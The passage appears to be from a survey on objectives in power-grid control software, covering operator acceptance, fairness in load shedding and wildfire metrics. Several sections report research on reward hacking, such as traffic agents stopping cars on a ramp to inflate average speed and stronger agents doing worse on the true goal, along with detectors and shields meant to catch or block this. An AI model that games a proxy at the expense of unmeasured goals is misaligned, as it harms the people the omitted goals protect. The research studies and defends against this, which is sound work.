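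Both tasks also had right answers. Records can show whether a person's income exceeds the median, but not whether plan C is better than plan A. Evidence can correct an operator's mistaken belief about cost or line loading, but experiments that score accuracy cannot measure whether it also improves a judgement about what a district's supply is worth.

### When controllers judged their own solutions

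*Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), describes an experiment in which sixteen experienced air traffic controllers resolved conflicts, meaning situations where aircraft were on courses that would bring them too close together. The controllers first solved the same conflicts several times in a simulator, without knowing that the conflicts recurred. Later, what looked like an automated adviser offered each controller either a replay of their own solution or a colleague's contrasting one. Both kinds of solution were safe.

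Across 512 pieces of advice, controllers accepted 75.0% of those that matched their own solutions and 56.6% of those that came from a colleague. They also responded to matching advice about a second faster. Acceptance therefore depends partly on style, even when the alternatives are equally workable.

Yet the controllers rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases. They had not recognised the solutions as their own and believed a machine had produced them. A designer who hopes to infer an operator's priorities from past choices has to explain these rejections.

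Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the explanation with 14 Swedish controllers. One possible explanation is that controllers are inconsistent. Ten of the 14 solved a repeated conflict the same way all four times, but the result depended on how "the same way" was defined. Westin reports in the thesis that controllers kept to a broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, while varying the direction and size of the turn. If grid operators are similar, their past choices may be a fair guide to the kind of plan they like, but not to an exact weight.

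The follow-up also tested whether controllers trust a human adviser more than a machine. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left too few rejections to compare the two. But two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a system that treats every acceptance as approval would get their preferences wrong.

In a larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and obtained usable data from 32. The advice followed the controller's own habits, the group's habits, or an optimisation that ignored both. No type of advice was best throughout. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario.

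The distance that the advice left between aircraft explained some of this. Controllers who usually left a similar distance tended to respond better to the optimised advice. Choosing that distance involves a trade-off, since a wider gap generally means a longer detour. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and it tended to make controllers who preferred a different distance more critical. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people decide whether advice suits the situation. That may well mean rejecting the advice, so on their view a low acceptance rate can be a sign that the explanation worked.

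### Does deferring the choice solve the problem?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a Pareto front only postpones the weighing of values, because one plan must eventually be chosen, whether by hidden weights, an arbitrary rule or a human who decides each case. Spizzirri objects that asking a human every time does not scale, and that what people choose does not establish what they ought to choose. The argument draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct exchange rate between euros and lost supply for the operator to discover.

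An operator who picks C over A still weighs supply against money, acting as if each percentage point of supply were worth at least €2,000.

But leaving the choice to the operator changes who makes the trade-off and when. A programmer who sets a weight in March cannot know that the district's clinic will have a broken generator in November. The operator on shift can find this out, give a reason for the choice and answer for it afterwards. If the choice turns out badly, others can examine it and the next shift can decide differently. None of this proves that the operator chose rightly, but the same is true when a programmer or regulator chooses, and accountability at least gives people a way to object. Berlin's view gives this reply some support, because if no formula is correct, a reasoned judgement about the particular case may be the best available.

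Spizzirri concedes that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and is mainly concerned with autonomous systems. The objection about scale also depends on the workload, because an operator can choose one switching plan an evening but not several hundred an hour.

The reply works best for trade-offs the operator has the authority to make. Being accountable to a grid company is different from being accountable to the town that loses power. A later section discusses how to combine different people's priorities.

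### Where the operator's choice runs out

Deferring to operators leaves the judgement with them only if they have time to make one. The controllers in Westin's thesis had 15 seconds to respond and typically took five or six. They accepted 74.6% of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. If grid operators react the same way, the software has the most influence on the evenings when the trade-offs are hardest.

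Somebody also has to decide what happens when advice expires before a controller responds. In the experiment, expired advice had no effect under one setting, and the software carried it out under the other. Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two settings produced no detectable difference. With several alarms at once, however, the default setting could settle the trade-off without anybody making a choice.

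Koster and colleagues explain that grid operators have time to compare plans a day ahead, but the forecast is still uncertain. By the time operators know what the problem is, they have little time left to act. The proposed interface therefore lets them explore several scenarios the day before. After a sudden failure, the operator instead limits the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, to get a single plan that can be adopted immediately.

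Nobody is likely to weigh the harm of an evening cut to a district against €100,000 in those few minutes. Operators could instead agree that afternoon on a ceiling for each district's cut or a range of acceptable rates, which the emergency search could then apply. This brings back the weights and limits that deferral was supposed to avoid, but the people setting them would know the day's conditions and could change them the next day.

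Even with plenty of time, operators can choose only from the plans they are shown, and both a weighted sum and a fixed shortlist can leave out good ones. When that happens, the hidden weighting that Spizzirri describes occurs in the filter instead of the final choice, and the operator cannot be held accountable for it. If the software recorded each plan it discarded and the rule that removed it, a reviewer could separate the operator's judgement from the designer's.

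The selection may also change what operators want. Westin warns that advice in a person's own style can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. If an assistant also learns from what operators accept, its training data will partly reflect which options it showed them earlier.

In their follow-up, Westin and colleagues suggest using this effect on purpose. A new system would at first imitate the controller, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grew, acting as a kind of trainer. This is attractive where everyone agrees on what "better" means, such as a shorter route with the same separation. But where "better" depends on how much a district's supply is worth in euros, the system would be changing the priorities it was supposed to learn.

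## What happens when a goal is left out or badly measured?

None of the three grid methods compared earlier includes cost or effects on customers, and such gaps are normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract, which seldom covers every situation. People working under an incomplete contract can also draw on a wider structure outside it, but a program that minimises line loading has only that objective to guide it.

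Whether a gap does harm depends largely on whether the missing goal competes with the listed ones for something scarce.

### When goals share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when they do compete. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several quantities, and more of each is always better.
- The quantities draw on a shared limit, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
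- Each quantity has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The software maximises a proxy, a score that rises with some of the quantities and leaves out at least one.
- The software continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the software settles on a final state, every omitted quantity ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the software could increase the proxy by lowering that quantity a little and using the freed resource to raise a listed quantity, so the state would not be final.

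Suppose a grid company has 100 crew hours a week to split between inspecting lines and servicing the back-up generators at clinics and pumping stations. The value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only inspections.

| Hours on inspections | Hours on generators | Value of inspections (the proxy) | Value of generator work | Total value |
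|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the company starts with 20 hours of inspections, the software's first changes are improvements. A manager who reviewed it at 50 hours would find both the proxy and the total higher than before. But the proxy then keeps rising while the total falls, and the company ends up worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system with four goals, shows the same pattern.

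The loss here is limited because the value of generator work cannot fall below zero. If a failed generator could kill people, the minimum would be far lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the minimum is low enough, the total can fall below any given level, whichever goals the proxy includes. Roughly, their condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to satisfy this condition. If every crew hour were worth the same on either task, the condition would not hold, and moving all 100 hours to inspections would leave the total unchanged.

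Grid switching does not always meet these assumptions. Many plans can tie on the listed goals, as they did on the congested Dutch day, and the safety of a town left out of the objective then depends on chance. As in the theorem, optimization favors exposing the town when doing so would reduce line loading a little further. This effect is probably strongest for resources that run out, such as crew time, redispatch budgets and spare line capacity.

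### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy goals in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They scored the agents on a separate "true" goal and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. The agents are small by today's standards, but the design still makes the problem easy to see.

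In the best-known case, an agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the agent is trained on a proxy, high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous highway cars then no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck. Similarly, a regional average of electricity supply could hide a small district without power.

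In the epidemic, the proxy covered infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Many people might prefer that policy, but it scored badly on the true goal because imposing restrictions before people can see an outbreak may cause unrest.

More capable agents did worse on the true goal under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one caused harm. The other five measured the wrong quantity, left one out or covered only part of the road, and four of them caused harm. Nine cases are few, but they suggest that designers should worry about what they measure at least as much as about the exact weights.

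The sudden drops matter for control rooms because a tool can pass its trial with a weak search and then fail when the search is upgraded, even if the objective hasn't changed. Historical data may not reveal the problem either. The proxy and the true goal were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where optimising the proxy did harm. A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and better agents generally also scored more points because they flew further.

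The insulin task raises a different difficulty, because researchers must decide whose goal is the true one and cannot settle this by simulation. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment to a poorer patient as the true goal. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved in emergency visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses these roles in a similar task, with health as the true goal and a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin.

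### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why a proxy that fits past data can fail. They start from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that the base policy produces. Average speed passes this test because fast traffic normally means short commutes. But drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data contain almost nothing about that situation, and optimising average speed leads the agent to stop there. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result reward hacking if the agent does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

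Their remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. If r is the correlation between proxy and true goal, they prove that

gain in true goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The formula measures gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The term χ² measures how much the new situations differ from the old ones. It is 0 if they are the same, and 1 if the situations the agent meets are on average twice as common as before. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true goal must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

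The table gives scores on the true goal, where higher (less negative) is better. The traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. The fourth column uses the best version of the penalty for each task.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
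| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, the agents achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 20% in the epidemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost. Staying close to familiar behaviour limits the damage from such an omission but gives the agent no information about the missing goal. These figures are also favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by how well the agent scored on the true goal, which a designer with only a proxy cannot see.

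The penalty works better when it compares the situations an agent reaches rather than its individual actions. If an agent gives a patient slightly too little insulin each time, no single dose is unusual, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

In a control room, the natural base policy is what operators already do. That policy fits their preference for the standard layout, but it would have been a disadvantage on the congested Dutch day, when every plan without overloads used a different layout.

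*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will almost always cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted and would be fairly harmless.

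The theorem by Marklund and colleagues assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies. Software that ranks 30 plans operators have already examined is far more limited. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This suggests that TenneT's fixed shortlist, besides being familiar to operators, helps by limiting how far the software can exploit a gap in its objective.

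### A grid agent that also damps oscillations

A 2026 study from the Technical University of Denmark gives a milder example of an omitted goal, the damping of oscillations. After a disturbance, the power flows and voltages on a grid oscillate. The damping ratio measures how fast an oscillation fades, and is positive if it fades and negative if it grows. A grid can be poorly damped even when every line is within its limit, so an agent that checks only for overloads may leave it in a fragile state.

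Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, trained two kinds of agent to run a simulated nine-bus grid by switching lines, changing generator output and adjusting voltages. Both kinds lost 25 points for each overloaded line, half a point for each overload that would follow the loss of a line, and further points for redispatch and voltage changes. One kind also gained 20 times the damping ratio of the slowest-fading oscillation. They trained each kind five times, then tested it on 500 new load patterns of 20 steps each.

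| Policy | Average score per load pattern |
|---|---|
| Acts only when there is an overload or an N-1 problem | −7.2 |
| Trained on overloads only | 51.2 to 53.0 |
| Trained on overloads and damping | 56.6 to 58.9 |

The score includes damping for all three policies, so the overload-only agents were bound to be at a disadvantage. The penalties for actual overloads are more informative, because they show that better damping came with almost no loss of security. For both kinds of agent, these penalties averaged at most 0.05 points per load pattern, equivalent to one overloaded line across all 500 patterns.

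The two kinds of agent differ by 5.6 points on average. If damping accounts for the whole difference, damping was about 1.4 percentage points higher on average over the 20 steps. The larger figures in the paper come from comparing the damping agent with the policy that mostly does nothing. In the agent's best case, damping ended at 15.4%, compared with 7.8% under that policy. Papadopoulos and colleagues also simulated short circuits in 20 cases, and the grid could withstand a longer fault under the damping agent in all of them.

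Only the damping agents used voltage adjustments. The overload-only agents had the same control, but their reward gave them little reason to use it. Their damping was still better on average than under the mostly idle policy. In the crew-hours example, leaving out a goal would have made results on that goal worse. Here the two goals hardly competed, so leaving out damping only meant that the agents missed an easy improvement.

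It is uncertain whether this holds on a real grid, because the test grid had only nine buses, the load patterns were artificial, and each training run took about 15 hours even at this size.

### Six ways to score the same fire risk

Sometimes a goal is in the objective but nobody can measure it directly. California's utilities switch off power lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting fires. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2024), in *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shutoff Cost Savings*, note that line failures cause fewer than 10% of the state's reported wildfires, but power lines started nine of its twenty most destructive ones. Switching off a line can also leave customers without power, so it matters which lines the utilities choose.

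Planners often start from a daily map that scores each square kilometre by its potential for large fires. A power line may cross dozens of squares, but an operator can only switch off the whole line, so the planner needs a single risk score for it. *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data* (Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to calculate that score. Three take the maximum, mean or total of the squares. The other three do the same but count only high-risk squares, which score more than one standard deviation above the previous year's average. The paper's example has three lines, which cross three, five and seven squares.

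| Measure | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Mean | 50 | 67 | 60 | line 2 |
| Total | 150 | 330 | 420 | line 3 |
| High-risk maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| High-risk mean | 33 | 57 | 29 | line 2 |
| High-risk total | 100 | 285 | 200 | line 2 |

The total accounts for a longer line having more places to fail, but it can rank a long line through mostly safe country above a short one through dry forest. The maximum captures the worst spot but leaves out the rest of the line.

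Piansky and colleagues then used the 2020 fire maps to apply the measures to a synthetic grid of about 11,000 lines, which follow the real routes of California's network. Each day, they switched off every line whose risk was above the 95th percentile for that measure. Over the year, this rule switched off 6,376 lines at least once under the maximum, 5,204 under the mean, 2,505 under the high-risk total and 1,206 under the total.

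Switching off fewer lines did not mean losing less supply. Using the high-risk total led to the largest loss over the year, while using the maximum switched off the most lines but lost less supply than other measures for most of the year. Piansky and colleagues deliberately switched off ten to a hundred times as many lines as utilities have in practice, so these amounts are not forecasts.

Piansky and colleagues also tried an optimiser that minimised lost supply while keeping the total risk of the lines left on no higher than under the percentile rule. It lost about 80% less supply. Part of the saving probably came from switching off more low-risk lines to keep on a few high-risk ones that carry essential power. The measured risk is the same, but if one very dangerous line is worse than several mild ones with the same combined score, the real risk has gone up. As with the cars on the ramp,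 the stronger the search, the more its result depends on the measure being right. The researchers accept that the optimiser may leave some high-risk areas exposed to spare customers elsewhere, and they do not name a best measure.

### When the map itself is the weak point

All six measures are based on the same map, the Wildland Fire Potential Index, and on the assumption that faults are equally likely everywhere. Greenough and colleagues question the map, which they describe as a measure of how flammable the vegetation is. They compare it with another index from the same US agency, which estimates the probability that a new fire will burn more than 500 acres.

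Southern California's Lake Fire began on 17 June 2015. At a nearby point on one test grid, the large-fire index rose by 307% between 11 and 22 June, while the flammability index rose by 36%. One fire is weak evidence, but the large-fire index also predicted monthly ignition probabilities better than the flammability index when tested against fire records from 2001 to 2020. Its error was 12% lower overall, and it was more accurate at eight of twelve locations.

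Greenough and colleagues then used each index to plan a day's shutoffs on a 24-bus grid, and tested the plans against 1,024 simulated combinations of line damage. Before the test, the two sets of plans had similar supply and, in nearly every case, similar costs, but they kept different lines on. Three of the best flammability-based plans kept the riskiest line in service, while none of the best large-fire plans did. The flammability-based plans had higher worst-case costs. In one comparison, both plans lost about three quarters of the supply at one bus, but the flammability-based plan also blacked out a second bus.

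On a 73-bus grid, the large-fire index gave the more favourable range of costs in 7 of 15 comparisons, and the flammability index did so in 2. These cost results are weaker evidence than the comparison with real fires, because the simulated damage came from ignition forecasts rather than records of damaged lines. Still, an operator comparing the plans in advance by cost and supply would have had no reason to doubt the large-fire index.

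### Adding the missing goal

The Danish study suggests that adding whatever is missing can require little sacrifice, but it is hard to know what is missing. Papadopoulos and colleagues recall the blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal. According to the official investigation, operators had acted to calm poorly damped oscillations, and their actions appear to have contributed to a fast rise in voltage, after which power plants disconnected in a cascade. An objective that covered overloads and damping but not voltage would leave out the same risk. The Danish agents have some protection because a fixed limit keeps generator voltage settings within 5% of the normal value.

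Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider how software could work without a complete list, by holding every unlisted quantity at its present level. This prevents the harm, but it can also prevent any improvement. If the generators keep their 80 crew hours, for example, there are no hours left to move. The software also needs a way to recognise effects on unlisted quantities.

Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective. With 20 hours on inspections and 80 on generators, an extra hour of inspections is worth about twice as much as an extra hour on generators, so a proxy that counts only inspections is safe for a while. It stops being safe at 50 hours each, and someone has to notice when that happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision produces steady improvement if the proxy always lists the goals where resources currently do the most good, the software wastes nothing,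 and it does not change the world too much between reviews. Reviewers therefore need to know the state of the generators even while the objective omits them.

### Blocking unsafe actions at the last moment

Designers can also enforce limits outside the learned reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) puts a safety check between a learning agent and a simulated grid. Before each action, the check simulates the grid one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its limit, the check blocks it and does nothing instead. The check works the same way however badly the agent has learned, unlike a penalty in the reward.

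Malik tested this on a 14-bus grid in 20 trials of up to 200 steps, forcing a line out of service in each trial.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary agent with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check roughly tripled the ordinary agent's survival, but peak loading still averaged 114%. Because the check can only reject actions, it does not help when a line fails and doing nothing also leads to an overload. A one-step simulation also misses overloads that build up later, as Malik acknowledges. The two-level agent, which chooses among broader switching goals, did best. The check blocked only one of its actions in every four trials, so its advantage probably comes mostly from how it makes decisions.

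On a much larger grid without forced outages, the two-level agent with a check did almost no better than the ordinary agent. Both survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 87% for the two-level agent and 88% for the ordinary one. Without the check, the two-level agent's peak loading was 98%.

The main limitation is that the check covers little besides line loading. It would pass a plan that puts a hospital at risk, as long as no line exceeded its limit. Laidlaw and colleagues point out more generally that using constraints shifts the problem from writing a reward to writing the right constraints. Such a check is useful for limits that engineers already know, but it doesn't protect a goal that nobody thought of.

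### Checking outcomes that nobody optimised

An audit can look for harm to a goal even when that goal is not in the objective. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this with detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one whose results were acceptable, and flagged harmful agents by how differently they acted in the same situations. The test measured how often a detector rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%.

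The three detectors with detailed results were inconsistent. One scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on the traffic task that measured speed only near the merge. Another scored 88.9% on a different traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Each of the three fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and an auditor who cannot observe the true goal would not know which to trust. Unusual behaviour is also ambiguous, because a much better plan looks unusual too.

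Measuring the neglected outcomes directly is more reliable where possible. A grid company could record how many homes each accepted plan leaves on a single supply line, and which districts lose power and for how long, then compare these figures with those from before the software was introduced. It would need separate figures for small districts, since an average could hide worsening there. Rare events are harder to audit. A town may spend a hundred evenings on a single line without an outage, so the company has to count those evenings as well as the outages. Given the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found, it should repeat the audit whenever the developers install a stronger search algorithm, even if the objective stays the same.

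## What does fairness cost when power must be cut?

When generators or lines fail, a grid operator's last resort is load shedding, which means cutting power to some customers. Most software for choosing which customers to cut minimises the total amount of power cut. The plan with the smallest total often puts nearly all of the cut on a few places. A fairer plan usually cuts somewhat more in total, and researchers call the increase, as a fraction of the smallest possible total, the price of fairness. Estimates range from about 1% to 1,000%, largely because the price of fairness depends heavily on why power is short.

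### Why the smallest total cut falls on a few places

Power lines lose some of the power they carry, and longer routes generally lose more. Suppose, with invented figures, that generators have to produce 1.02 MW for every megawatt that reaches a nearby town and 1.08 MW for every megawatt that reaches a remote one. If generation falls 10.8 MW short, an operator can close the gap by cutting 10 MW in the remote town, about 10.6 MW in the nearby one, or about 10.3 MW split equally between them. Software that minimises the total cut therefore puts all of it on the remote town, although splitting it equally would add only about 0.3 MW.

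Line limits can leave even less choice. If the lines into an area are full, cutting demand outside the area does not help the people inside it. New Orleans is in an area where this can happen. On 25 May 2025 there was enough power elsewhere in the region, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025), but the grid operator MISO could not get it into the city. MISO gave two utilities, Entergy and Cleco, 30 minutes to cut specified amounts. About 100,000 Entergy customers across four parishes were affected, according to a resolution by the Louisiana state representative Bayham (2025).

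### Spreading the cut on a 14-bus grid

In *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) measured what is lost by making power cuts fair. They simulated a standard 14-bus test grid with customers at eleven of the buses. To stress the grid, they doubled demand to 518 MW and removed the largest generator. The remaining generators can produce 440 MW, so the operator must cut at least 78 MW, plus whatever the lines lose.

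For each bus i, the cut share is the fraction of its demand that goes unserved:

sᵢ = power cut at bus i / demand at bus i

Fang and colleagues then adapt the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n(n − 1) × average share)

Here n is the number of buses. The index is 0 if every bus loses the same share, and 1 if only one bus loses anything. If three of eleven buses lose equal shares and the others lose nothing, the index is 0.8.

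The program minimises generation cost plus a penalty of $500,000 for every megawatt-hour cut, subject to a cap on the index. With the cap at 1, where it has no effect, the cuts fell on buses 3, 10 and 14, and the index was close to 0.8. Bus 14 lost almost all of its 29.8 MW of demand. Bus 3 lost more megawatts, but its demand is by far the largest, so it lost a moderate share of it.

Tightening the cap to 0.05 spread the cuts over many more buses in nearly equal shares. The cost rose by 1.27%, from $40.65 million to $41.16 million, and the total cut rose by 1.03 MW. Almost all of the cost is the penalty, which implies that the total cut rose from about 81 MW to 82 MW. The 1.27% is therefore essentially the increase in power cut and does not measure the harm from the outages. If losing the last few megawatts hurts a town more than losing the first few, the even plan may do less harm despite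 its larger total.

The result comes from one failure on one small grid, where the problem was a shortage of generation, which cutting demand at almost any bus helps to relieve. The index also compares buses rather than homes. To cut 16% of the demand at a bus, an operator would normally disconnect some streets completely and leave the rest connected. Homes at the same bus share the burden equally only if the operator rotates the outage, in which case each would lose power for about an hour during a six-hour shortage.

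### An index that improves when everyone is worse off

The index is flawed because larger cuts can make a plan look fairer. If two districts of equal size lose 10% and 30% of their supply, the index is 0.5. If they lose 30% and 50%, it is 0.25, so the plan looks twice as fair although both districts are worse off. The gap is 20 percentage points in each case, but the index measures it relative to the average cut, which has doubled.

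The high penalty in the 14-bus study limits this problem. Since every extra megawatt-hour cut adds $500,000 to the cost, the program meets the cap by moving cuts between places wherever it can. Cutting both districts by 20% lowers the index to 0 without raising the total, so the program would select that over cuts of 30% and 50%.

An operator cannot always move cuts, though. Suppose a damaged line forces one district to lose 30% whatever the operator does, and the cap on the index is 0.25. The program must then raise the other district's cut from 10% to 18%, without restoring power to anyone. The penalty keeps this increase as small as the cap allows, but no penalty can prevent it, because the cap is a constraint. An operator who uses such a cap should watch the largest cut as well as the index, and stop tightening the cap when the largest cut no longer falls.

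### What other ideas of fairness would do

The Gini cap is one of many options. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of local grids, most of them about whose solar panels to restrict, and identifies five broad ideas of fairness. The most common is egalitarian, which spreads the burden as equally as possible. Proportional schemes relate the burden to each customer's demand or capacity. The others reward people's contributions, explicitly trade efficiency against equality, or switch from one of these two aims to the other at a threshold. According to the review, researchers often invent their own measures and seldom state the price of fairness, which makes their schemes hard to compare.

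The table shows what some of these ideas would mean for three buses in the 14-bus grid. The first row comes from the simulation. The other rows come from dividing the 78 MW shortage by simple arithmetic, without accounting for losses or line limits.

| Rule | Bus 3 (188.4 MW) | Bus 11 (7 MW) | Bus 14 (29.8 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | largest cut in MW | nothing | almost everything |
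| Equal amounts | 7.1 MW (4%) | 7 MW (100%) | 7.1 MW (24%) |
| Equal shares | 28.4 MW (15%) | 1.1 MW (15%) | 4.5 MW (15%) |
| Equal shares, with bus 14 protected | 30.1 MW (16%) | 1.1 MW (16%) | nothing |

Cutting the same amount from every bus is a poor choice here because it blacks out the smallest one. Cutting the same percentage looks more reasonable, and protecting one medium-sized bus raises the cut to each of the others by less than one percentage point. But that increase grows as more buses are protected. If half of all demand were exempt, the other half would lose 30%.

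A rule that rewards contributions could spare households whose batteries feed the grid. That might encourage people to buy batteries, but in an emergency it would favour those who could afford them. A threshold rule could minimise the total cut until some district was about to lose its clinic and water pumps, and only then spread the cuts across districts.

The max-min rule, which does the best it can for whoever is worst off, gives the same answer as equal shares when cuts can move freely between districts, but differs when they cannot. Suppose three districts use 100 MW each. A damaged line forces the first to lose 40 MW, and the other two must lose another 40 MW between them. Strict equality would cut all three by 40 MW, wasting 40 MW. Max-min allows the second district to lose 40 MW and the third nothing, because the worst-off district still loses 40 MW. Leximin, which then helps the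 next worst off, cuts the other two by 20 MW each.

*Fairly Wired* (2025) applies leximin to countries where demand regularly exceeds supply. In its model, a household receives either all the power it needs or none, because appliances such as washing machines can't run on partial power. Fairness concerns how much of the time each household is connected. In one example, three households need 2 kW each and the station supplies 4 kW. The line to household 2 runs through household 1, so household 2 can have power only when household 1 does, which leaves none for household 3. Households 2 and 3 must therefore take turns, and the worst-off household can be connected at most half the time. Max-min would allow household 1 to be disconnected half the time too. Leximin keeps it connected throughout, because disconnecting it would help nobody.

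Finding such schedules is hard. *Fairly Wired* proves that even deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The problem remains NP-hard when all the households connect directly to the station. For networks shaped like a tree, as local grids usually are in normal operation, the paper gives a reasonably fast algorithm that gets as close to the leximin schedule as the user wants.

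### When damaged lines cause the shortage

Fairness can require much more additional load shedding when the problem is the network itself. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, also used a 14-bus grid, but they damaged five lines at a time and tested 9,765 combinations that made some load shedding unavoidable. They first gave two loads double weight in the total. Those two loads' share of the cut fell from 15.8% to 9.8%, but other loads took it over, and the average Gini index barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85. Weights can give some loads priority, but they do not spread the cuts more evenly among the other loads.

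Minimising the largest single cut spread the burden, but in the worst case it raised the total to eleven times the minimum. This is probably because, as with max-min, smaller cuts do not count. If one load has to lose 5 MW, a plan that also cuts 5 MW from each of the other ten is equally good by this rule, even though its total is eleven times as large. Leximin would avoid these unnecessary cuts, as would a second calculation that minimised the total without raising the largest cut.

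Sundar and colleagues also tried raising each cut to a power before adding the cuts up, so that large ones count for more. They report that using the tenth power increased the total cut more than 7,000-fold in one case. This must be a numerical error, because such a rule provably cannot multiply the total by more than the number of loads. The error may come from scenarios where the necessary cut was close to zero.

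They prefer a constraint, which they call ε-fairness. If dᵢ is the number of megawatts cut at load i, a plan has to satisfy

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ

At ε = 0 every plan meets the fairness requirement, and at ε = 1 only plans that cut the same amount everywhere do. Every scenario had a solution up to ε = 0.5, but only 634 of the 9,765 had one at ε = 1. The price of fairness measures how much more power is cut than necessary, so a price of 1.42 means cutting 142% more. Across the scenarios compared, it was at most 0.24 at ε = 0.1, 1.42 at ε = 0.5 and 4.02 at ε = 0.9.

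The constraint works well with priorities. At ε = 0.6, doubling the weight of the two loads reduced their share of the total cut from 17.9% to 2.5%. But it shares a flaw with the Gini index, because it treats the same gap in megawatts as fairer when both cuts are larger. Cuts of 10 and 30 MW pass up to ε = 0.64, while cuts of 30 and 50 MW pass up to ε = 0.90. It also compares cuts in megawatts rather than as shares of demand, which is partly why full equality is rarely possible on a grid with loads of very different sizes.

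Together, the two 14-bus studies suggest that spreading a generation shortage adds little to the total power cut, but that insisting on equality after line damage can be very wasteful. An assistant could help an operator tell these cases apart by reporting how much supply others get back for each extra megawatt cut for fairness.

### Computing a fair plan in time

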